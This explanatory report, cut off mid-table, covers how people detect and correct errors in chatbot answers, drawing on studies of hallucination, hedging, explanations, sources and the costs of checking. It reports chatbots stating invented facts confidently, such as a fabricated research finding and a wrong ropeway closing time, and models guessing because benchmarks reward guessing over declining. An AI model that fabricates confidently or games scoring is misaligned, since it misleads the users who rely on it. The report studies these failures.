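# How quickly users and markets detect and correct errors in chatbot answers

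## What counts as detecting and correcting an error

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models, which learn from a huge body of text to predict the next words and are then trained further to be useful. Their answers are often right, but a wrong answer usually sounds as fluent and confident as a right one, so readers need something other than tone to detect the mistake.

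A *confident error* is a wrong statement worded with no sign of doubt. *Detection* happens when someone establishes, rather than just suspects, that the statement is wrong. *Correction* happens when someone fixes the error in the user's belief, in the document that used the answer, or in the system that produced it. A user can correct their own belief within seconds even if the system is never corrected.

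### Why a wrong answer can sound sure

Chatbots invent answers partly because some facts rarely appear in their training text. Country capitals appear many times, but a private person's birthday may appear once or never, and it can't be worked out from the rest of the text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that, after the first stage of training, a model's rate of invented answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though its wrong answers will still look like birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if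 the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that invented answers are avoidable. But most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

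A chatbot's wording gives users little help in spotting errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly downloadable models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but 40% of unhedged answers were still wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers.

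### From error to correction

In 2025 Dana Yao, who runs a blog about travel in Japan, and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen, on the island of Itsukushima. They set off at 15:00, as the chatbot had told them to, expecting to take the last ropeway car down at 17:30. Yao told the BBC for *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* that the ropeway had already closed when they got to the station, leaving them stuck on the mountain top. Correcting a chatbot's error, such as a wrong closing time, takes seven steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

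1. **The error appears.** ChatGPT gives 17:30. If nobody reads that line of the plan, nothing further happens.
2. **A reader doubts it.** Half past five is an ordinary closing time, with nothing about it to invite suspicion.
3. **The reader checks.** A hiker with a doubt may have no phone signal, or no patience.
4. **The reader establishes that the answer is wrong.** A check can fail too: an old timetable might appear to confirm 17:30.
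5. **The reader corrects a belief or a document.** The couple corrected their belief at a closed station, too late to ride down. Anyone they had sent the plan to would still have had the wrong time.
6. **Someone reports it.** A stranded hiker may simply grumble and go home. Yao spoke to a reporter. The earliest press report dates from September 2025, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, followed only in August 2026.
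7. **The system changes.** The database entry lists three press reports and no repair to ChatGPT.

The couple skipped the second and third links altogether; the closed station did the work of a check.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people suspected, noticed and reported errors in an AI assistant's answers. In the experiment, 180 people used the assistant to make everyday decisions, such as buying and installing a smart lock, and were given a written list of requirements. Each person read three answers, two of which each broke one requirement, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the list required it within one. Half of the participants first answered questions from the assistant about their preferences, and the other half got their answers directly. People in the second group said afterwards that they had at least suspected a problem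 in 73% of the faulty answers and had noticed the specific fault in 50%. They named the fault in a written request for changes in 38%. The 38% comes from what people wrote at the time, but the first two figures rest on what they remembered after the experimenters had explained each fault, so hindsight may have inflated them.

Across both groups, people were much less likely to accept the faulty paragraph if they noticed the fault, but merely suspecting something made little difference. Those who noticed nothing accepted it 92% of the time, those who only suspected something 90%, and those who noticed the fault 24%. In that last 24% of cases, people detected the error but did not correct it.

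Software that checks other software has a similar gap. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a system that looks for wrong claims while a language model is writing and repairs the ones it catches. On formation energy (the energy a compound takes up or gives off as it forms from its elements), the system caught 19% of the wrong cases, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. The remaining errors were ones the system had missed, not ones it had failed to repair. Adding a second detector, which flags an answer when repeated attempts at the same question disagree, raised detection to 94–95% wherever the system could extract a value. Accuracy did not improve, because a flag does not supply the right number. By the definition above, such a flag is closer to a doubt than to a detection.

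Some cases don't fit the chain neatly. A reader who rejects a wrong answer on a hunch avoids the harm without detecting the error. One who "catches" a mistake in a correct answer has raised a false alarm. A company may release a new model that happens to give the right ropeway time, which corrects the system although nobody detected the error, and leaves saved copies of the old plan unchanged. With AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip, noticing a wrong result is only the first step in correcting it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise such agents and saw them repeatedly confirm the result, diagnose which step went wrong, correct it and redo the rest. In their later test with 48 people, pausing for checks during the task cut completion time by about 13.5% compared with a single check at the end.

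### Three routes to detection

An error can come to light through the text itself, through a comparison with a source, or through the consequences of acting on it.

Errors are easiest to detect from the text itself. A total may not add up, two paragraphs may contradict each other, or a claim may clash with something the reader already knows. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. They found that 68% had knowingly encountered "hallucinations", plausible falsehoods from a language model. More than half of that group said they recognized the error by the poor quality of the content. Because the finding covers only errors that users noticed, it doesn't show how many well-written ones they missed.

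Readers can find plausible-looking errors by comparing a chatbot's answer with other sources. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable reply about checking, 25% described comparing answers with other sources, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Readers who check only in those cases won't make the comparison when nothing in the answer looks odd to them, a problem Kelley and colleagues also point out.

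A small pilot that Zheng and colleagues ran before their main experiment shows how much detection depends on what users must compare an answer with. Each of 21 people read one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that misreported a source. Six caught the broken requirement, which they could see by rereading their own list of requirements, while one caught the factual error, which they could find only by opening the source.

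Users can learn of an error from its consequences without having suspected the answer. Consequences provide *ground-truth feedback*, meaning later information that shows whether an answer was right. This feedback often comes after the harm, and for many errors it never comes. If ChatGPT had instead named a time for the last car that was an hour too early, the couple would have caught an earlier car and gone home pleased with the advice. That would have been a *silent error*, one whose consequences never lead anyone back to the answer that caused them. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One of them had noticed none but could not "rule out being affected", and probably nobody else can rule it out either.

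### Private errors and public ones

Most chatbot answers have one reader. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a transcript in which ChatGPT tells a student that the mean of some scores is 11. The student asks whether it isn't 12.167, ChatGPT apologises and agrees, and the student moves on to the next question. The error was detected and corrected in a single turn, but only that student benefited, because no other user learned of the mistake.

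A published error is different because all readers see the same text, so one reader who speaks up can get it fixed for everyone. Some readers also have a reason to check closely, such as an opposing lawyer reading a court filing that contains an invented citation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Everyone who handled the text before it went on sale had missed them.

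An error that a chatbot repeats to thousands of people in separate chats falls between the two. It has as many readers as a newspaper article, but each sees it privately. Even if a thousand of them detect it, the next user is just as exposed to it unless some of them report it and the company acts on the reports.

### Catch rate and detection delay

The *catch rate*, written q, is the probability that a given reader or check identifies an error as an error. It depends on both the reader and the error, so no chatbot or person has a single q. In the pilot just described, q was about 0.29 for broken requirements and 0.05 for misreported sources, but both figures are rough because the pilot had only 21 people. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of readings, between an error's appearance and its detection.

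If n readers work independently and each catches an error with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Independent readers | All miss it, q = 0.05 | All miss it, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |

If each reader has a 20% chance of catching the error (q = 0.2), a single reader will probably miss it, but at least one of twenty readers will almost certainly catch it. On average, the first catch takes 1/q readings, which is five here. A web page with a hundred readers a day reaches five readings in a little over an hour, while a private chat may only ever be read once.

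The formula counts every reader who detects the error, but a detection helps other people only if the reader reports it. If only one in ten of the people who detect the error report it, the chance that any given reader reports it is 0.02, compared with a 0.2 chance of detecting it. The chance that none of twenty readers reports it is then about 67%.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that readers catch errors independently. Suppose a fifth of all errors are obvious to everybody and the rest are invisible to everybody. Each reader still catches 20% of errors, so q is still 0.2, but twenty readers now miss 80% of them, the same as one reader would. Real audiences fall between independence and this complete overlap. Readers will miss the same errors if they share a misconception or if none of them can access the source.

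For two readers the effect has an exact form. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write p₁ and p₂ for the rates at which two checkers accept false claims (each p is 1 − q in the notation above) and ρ for the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the correlation is 0.3, about 2.5% do. In the worst case, the weaker checker misses every false claim that the better one misses, so 5% get past both and the weaker checker adds nothing.

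This matters for the common habit of asking one chatbot to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models on the same questions and finds that they often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave matching answers on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a checker from a different family of models helps only somewhat. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that, on one of their measures, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much independent information as two votes. As a rough illustration, the formula with q = 0.2 implies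 that nine independent checkers would miss 13% of errors and two would miss 64%.

The average time to detect an error can be misleading when a few errors last much longer than the rest. Hoax articles on Wikipedia are a useful example because their dates are on record, although people wrote them rather than chatbots. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) covers hoaxes from across the encyclopedia's history. According to *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), editors detected 92% of them within the first day, while about 1% survived for more than a year. As a simplified example, if 99 hoaxes each lasted one day and one lasted 400, the average delay would be about five days, even though 99 of the 100 were caught in one.

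Even those figures cover only known hoaxes. A hoax that nobody has found has no detection date, so it is left out of the average. If readers catch 60 of 100 chatbot errors after one day and never catch the other 40, the average delay among detected errors is one day. It would still be one day if they had caught only six. A better measure is the share of all errors detected within an hour, a day or a year, though it requires an estimate of how many errors remain undetected, which statisticians have methods for making. An undetected error also does not become steadily more likely to be found as time passes. The Wikipedia hoaxes that had lasted longest were the most likely to continue undetected, because the easy ones had been caught on the first day.

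## Spotting an error from the answer alone

A private chat has only one reader, who can judge an answer only by its text and their own knowledge until they open another page. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

A feature of the text helps a reader detect errors only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, or the reverse. A feature may also change how readily people believe an answer, even if it is equally common in both. Hedges are a weak sign of error, appearing in about 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones in Sadi and colleagues' figures.

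### What style gives away

Apple lets app developers use a small language model that runs on the user's device. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether visible features of this model's answers reveal its errors. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 features of each answer that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific detail and the stated confidence, and trained a program to tell right answers from wrong ones using only those features.

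The program had an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible version had 0.57. AUROC is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Both versions did slightly better than chance but fell short of 0.60, which Pandey and colleagues had set as the lowest score of any practical use.

Three other small models gave similar results: 0.54 for Google's Gemma, 0.59 for Meta's Llama and 0.64 for Mistral's Ministral. Pandey and colleagues write that the errors of Apple's model are harder to see than those of the other models, but their figures show that Gemma's are very slightly harder. Ministral's score suggests that style reveals errors a little more in some models than in others.

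The program could measure an answer's length and readability but not its meaning, so it could not detect an error such as calling Sydney the capital of Australia. The result therefore applies to readers who know nothing about the subject, who have almost no way to tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong.

Pandey and colleagues also gave the model 110 questions that rest on a false assumption, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model answered 69% of them confidently without pointing out the false assumption. Anyone who asks such a question in earnest already believes the assumption, so they won't spot the error from their own knowledge.

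### Fluency, certainty and length

Fluency makes a chatbot's answer more persuasive but is hardly any guide to whether the answer is right. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that warmth also increased agreement with incorrect answers. In the Apple audit, guessing which of two answers was right from their readability alone would have succeeded about 52% of the time.

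Wording that expresses certainty can help users judge an answer when the model's certainty tracks its accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and told them to state a level of certainty. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 19% of the questions wrong overall but only 11% of those it answered in strong terms such as "I am 100% sure", so its strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got about 77% of the German questions wrong, both overall and when it used strong wording.

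Readers can't see which kind of model they are using. Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to the wording of answers. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, and chose whether to rely on the chatbot's answer or look it up. They saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's...", so they had to judge it by its wording.

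| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both rates multiplied together | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is an estimate of how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o words it strongly. It assumes that people are no more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones, which is reasonable because they could not see the answers. The figure is highest for Japanese, even though GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese. The same speakers who heeded a hedge in English were more likely to disregard one in Japanese, where hedging is an ordinary part of polite speech and is a weaker sign of doubt.

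People relied even more on plain statements ("The answer is...") than on strongly worded ones. Chatbots seldom say how certain they are unless asked, so most users read plain statements.

Developers can make the wording more informative. In online experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, described by UC Irvine (2025), 301 people each judged a language model's answers to 40 exam-style questions. When they saw the model's usual answers and explanations, they consistently overestimated how often it was right. The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, with phrases ranging from "I am not sure the answer is A" to "I am sure the answer is A". People's confidence followed the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual wording leaves out this information about the model's confidence, so readers can't recover it by studying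 an answer more closely.

These participants were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate. In the Apple audit, length separated right from wrong factual answers no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.51) but did somewhat better on school mathematics problems (0.68). Pandey and colleagues suggest that length reflects difficulty when a model works through a problem. If so, a long solution is a mild reason for doubt, and readers are wrong to find it reassuring.

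### Explanations and displayed reasoning

An explanation gives the reader more statements to check, which should make errors easier to find, but it also makes an answer look better supported. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both effects with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three clickable sources. The explanations came from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and the sources from the search chatbot Perplexity.

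*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in a smaller experiment. High-school graduates were given mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the working it writes out before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining groups read an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, arguing either for the answer or both for and against it.

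| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
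| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |

The two experiments had different baselines, so the useful comparison is between rows within each experiment. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones from the start.

In both experiments, one-sided explanations made users more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, which is the danger both papers stress. But acceptance of right answers rose more, by 11 points against 5 in the larger experiment and by 14 against 4 in the smaller one. Kim and colleagues don't list that difference among their statistically significant results, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, explanations help users a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, though much of their effect is to make users accept answers whether or not they are right.

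In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides, while people given no explanation judged 53.8% correctly. These results are also more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so even the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance.

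A better reason for caution is that people judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases they judged 87% of the answers to be right, although only half of all the answers were, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged only 36% of the answers to be right, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

### Contradictions and omissions

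A contradiction is the best sign of an error that a text can offer, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. These figures suggest that a contradiction is good evidence of an error, but three quarters of the wrong answers didn't contain one.

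Even one quarter may be too high an estimate for ordinary use. The researchers got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. This may produce more contradictions than a model's own mistakes do, because the model may have the correct figures and still have to argue against them. Kim and colleagues thought the explanations resembled replies to the question alone, but they did not count contradictions in those replies.

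Readers often overlooked or disregarded the contradictions. They accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

People do much better when asked to look for a mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each: a picture and a short text about a social situation, followed by a model's moral verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers either left it sound or introduced one kind of flaw. They then asked participants whether it contained a factual or logical error.

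| Reasoning | People who reported an error | After allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | – |
| A necessary step left out | 39% | 28% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 63% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 60% |

The last column assumes that 16% of people would have reported an error whatever they read, and gives an estimate of how many of the rest detected the flaw. Omissions are hardest to find because nothing on the page is false, so the reader has to work out what is missing. Omissions may also be the most common flaw. Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models that handle both pictures and text, and found omissions more often than contradictions or inventions.

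The high figure for invented details doesn't apply to most chatbot answers. Participants had the picture and the text in front of them, so they could see when the reasoning mentioned something that wasn't there. Someone who asks a chatbot for a historical date has nothing similar to compare the answer with. In all the figures, a "yes" also counted as a detection even if the person didn't say what the error was, so the catch rate as this report defines it is probably lower.

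Park and colleagues also varied the tone and found that confident phrases such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report an error. They estimate that someone with a 50% chance of reporting an error when the wording was neutral would have about a 38% chance when it was confident. Part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, because the estimate includes cases where the reasoning was sound. People's agreement with the verdict and stated trust in the system hardly changed, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect.

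A general warning can also help. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment with 419 people in which readers warned about hallucinations gave lower accuracy ratings than unwarned readers to texts with small or large inventions. The warning had no significant effect on ratings of genuine texts. If readers had been unable to tell the texts apart, it should have lowered all the ratings. Some readers apparently notice signs of error but don't act on them until they have a reason to be suspicious.

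### Listed sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a list of sources was the only addition that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People got 53% of the questions right with sources alone, compared with 45% with the bare answer and 48% with an explanation. Each question had two possible answers, so even 53% is close to chance, but the researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions and made half of the chatbot's answers wrong.

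Much of the benefit of having sources probably came from reading them, which means looking beyond the answer itself. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Seeing a list of sources mostly reassures people. When Theta's bare answer was wrong, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge pairs of answers from a system that looks up documents before replying, first without supporting material and then with it. Showing the source passages raised trust more than the other additions they tried, but only for factual or technical questions, and people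 did not always trust the better answers more.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources would probably be just as reassuring to readers who don't open them, since the list would look much the same, but less helpful to careful readers.

### Older experiments and current chatbots

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer among the best. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, GPT-4V is older, and Apple's model is small enough to run on a laptop. Pandey and colleagues only guess that their result extends to other models or later versions.

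The findings about readers should hold for longer than the findings about models. People who find a long, fluent or well-explained answer convincing will probably react the same way whichever model wrote it, at least until experience teaches them otherwise. How often wrong answers contain a hedge or a contradiction depends on the model. Simple slips like the one about Brazil's population should become rarer as models improve, which would remove one of the few good cues for telling wrong answers from right ones. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning, so the weaker result for summaries is more relevant to their users than the result for full traces.

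The remaining cues also become harder to use as models improve, because a larger share of the answers that raise suspicion are right. Half the answers were wrong in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues. Suppose instead that 5% are wrong, and that readers report errors at the rates in Park and colleagues' experiment, which were 39% for answers with an omission and 16% for sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would report about 20 of the 50 wrong ones and about 150 of the 950 right ones, so only about 12% of their reports would be correct. With the same 5% error rate and the rates from Sadi and colleagues, a hedged answer would have about an 11% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 4%. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would discard roughly eight right answers for each wrong one.

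### How far expertise protects

Knowing the subject seems the obvious way to spot an error. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with a colleague. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It did not examine memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*).

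Illingworth writes that he caught the error "only because the paper is mine". The summary read well, and he points out that an exact figure makes a sentence feel checked. Another specialist in poetry and public engagement might have had no reason to reject the claim. A reader relying on memory can tell that a finding is invented only if they know the paper well enough to be sure the finding isn't in it.

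Reports in November 2026 described a Radboud University study with a less encouraging result, in which Tolkien readers missed errors on their own subject. This result and Illingworth's case are compatible if spotting an error depends on knowing the specific fact rather than the general subject. A devoted reader may know the plot of a long novel thoroughly but be unsure of a date or a minor character's parentage, and so could miss an error in one of those details. This is one possible explanation, and a single researcher's anecdote can't settle it.

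In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants said before each problem whether they knew the answer at once, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it.

| Familiarity with the problem | Correct judgments, answer only | Correct judgments, with full reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80% | 64% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 62% |
| Could not solve it | 47% | 59% |

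When people saw only the answer, those who thought they might be able to solve the problem judged it no better than those who could not. People who knew the answer did much better. People in the top row also had to write down their own answer before seeing the model's, an advantage chatbot users rarely have. Even so, 29% of the answers they accepted in the answer-only group were wrong.

The reasoning trace helped people who didn't know the answer and seems to have hurt those who did, perhaps by leading some of them to abandon a correct answer. However, the drop from 80% to 64% may be due to chance. The researchers had chosen problems that few participants could solve, so the groups in the top row are probably small.

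Expertise therefore helps readers catch errors most when they already know the answer. Experts do ask such questions, for example when they test a chatbot or use it to draft something familiar. But a historian who asks for a date has usually forgotten it, and may be little better than anyone else at noticing that the chatbot got that date wrong.

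## Deciding whether to check an answer

A historian who asks a chatbot for a forgotten date can be nearly sure of it after a few minutes with a reference work, but many dates aren't worth those minutes. Checking every answer would use up much of the time the chatbot saved, though a user who never checks will sometimes act on an error.

### The checking rule

Whether a check pays depends on four quantities: the chance p that the answer is wrong, the catch rate q of the check, the loss L that the user avoids by catching the error, and the cost c of checking. A check catches an error with probability p × q, so it saves p × q × L on average. It is worth making when

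p × q × L > c.

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, each caught error saves $40, and the check takes $1 worth of time. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves $1.80 on average, so the user should make it. The average saving falls to 36 cents if the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, and the user should then accept the answer without checking.

| Per 1,000 answers | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 1% of the time |
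|---|---|---|
| What the user should do | Check every answer | Check none |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 45 | 0 |
| Errors left standing | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of checks plus uncaught errors | $1,200 | $400 |

Users of the more accurate chatbot leave twice as many errors uncorrected, because they have good reason to stop checking. They are still much better off, but people who only read what these users go on to write would see more errors with the more accurate chatbot.

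In this example, checking is not worthwhile when the error rate is below about 2.8%, which is c / (q × L). Once the chatbot improves past that point, users stop checking and uncaught errors jump from about 3 per 1,000 answers to about 28. They don't fall back to 3 until the chatbot is wrong only 0.3% of the time. Real users differ in what they stand to lose and how long a check takes them, so they would stop checking at different points and the increase would be more gradual.

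Users can also apply the rule to decide which answers to check. In the earlier example of a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, a hedged answer had about an 11% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 4%. If an error costs $20 instead of $40, a check pays only when the chance of error is above 5.6%. It is then worth checking only the hedged answers, which would catch about 11 of the 50 errors.

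A check can also lose money by rejecting a right answer. If this happens in 2% of checks on right answers and loses $40 each time, it adds 76 cents to the average cost of a check at the 5% error rate, and the check worth $1.80 barely pays. Users also have to guess p, and the people in the UC Irvine experiments guessed too low when they read a model's usual answers. Finally, users may count only their own losses. Someone who pastes a wrong dose into a public forum has little to lose, even if the error could seriously harm a reader.

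### Who checks, and when

People seem to weigh the effort of checking an answer against the stakes, though not by explicit calculation. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour each on tasks from their own work. Six reported inaccuracies that they accepted without looking further. One noticed that a summary named the wrong version of a model but left it, because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same researcher did follow up an unclear statement about where a dataset came from, which was the purpose of the task.

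Several of the researchers put off checking until they were ready to use the information in a paper or thesis. This makes sense under the rule, since an error in an unused answer does little harm. But waiting lengthens the detection delay, and it works only if researchers remember which claims they haven't checked.

The way these users handled summaries is harder to defend. They checked parts of summaries of papers they knew, usually because something clashed with what they remembered, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. Checking is more useful for unfamiliar papers, because a reader who already knows a paper has some chance of noticing an error unaided.

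For many people, checking looks more like a habit than a decision about each answer. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web search button beneath it. A browser extension recorded which sites they opened. Of these people, 82 opened ordinary websites on every question, 63 never opened one, and only 54 checked some answers and not others. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference. The habits may be less extreme in the wider population, since most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

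Opening more websites did not make people more accurate either, which may be largely due to the study's design. For each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the misleading answer that appeared most often in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. In the rule's terms, q was low. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but they did not do better on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. The advantage may therefore come from differences between people rather than from the tools.

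Many people skip a check even when it takes only one click. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to put a question to a health chatbot, which gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people saw only the answer, and some also saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others got a button that checked the claim against evidence, which some had to click and others could ignore. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people with a choice clicked it. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among those who clicked the button.

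People who choose to click the optional button may already be more sceptical, so a plain comparison probably overstates the button's effect. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt true answers.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm tone had no detectable effect on checking but roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. It raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that effect and the effect across all answers both fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may simply make people more agreeable, which weakens the evidence for treating it as a danger specific to errors, as Yazan and colleagues do.

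### Accepting wrong answers to puzzles

Researchers distinguish *trust*, a person's belief about how reliable a chatbot is, from *reliance*, whether the person uses its answer, because the two can differ. *Overreliance* is using a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. By these definitions, the 82 people who looked up every question were not underrelying, because confirming a right answer and then using it is not rejecting it. Yazan and colleagues, however, count constant checking as a form of underreliance.

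Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured overreliance in three experiments and pooled the results for 1,372 people. Participants worked through seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification for each.

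The table's two middle columns cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, which they did about half the time. The last column compares accuracy on puzzles without a chatbot with accuracy on all puzzles where one was available.

| Experiment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not followed | Accuracy without and with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 359 people | 80% | 7% | 46%, 51% |
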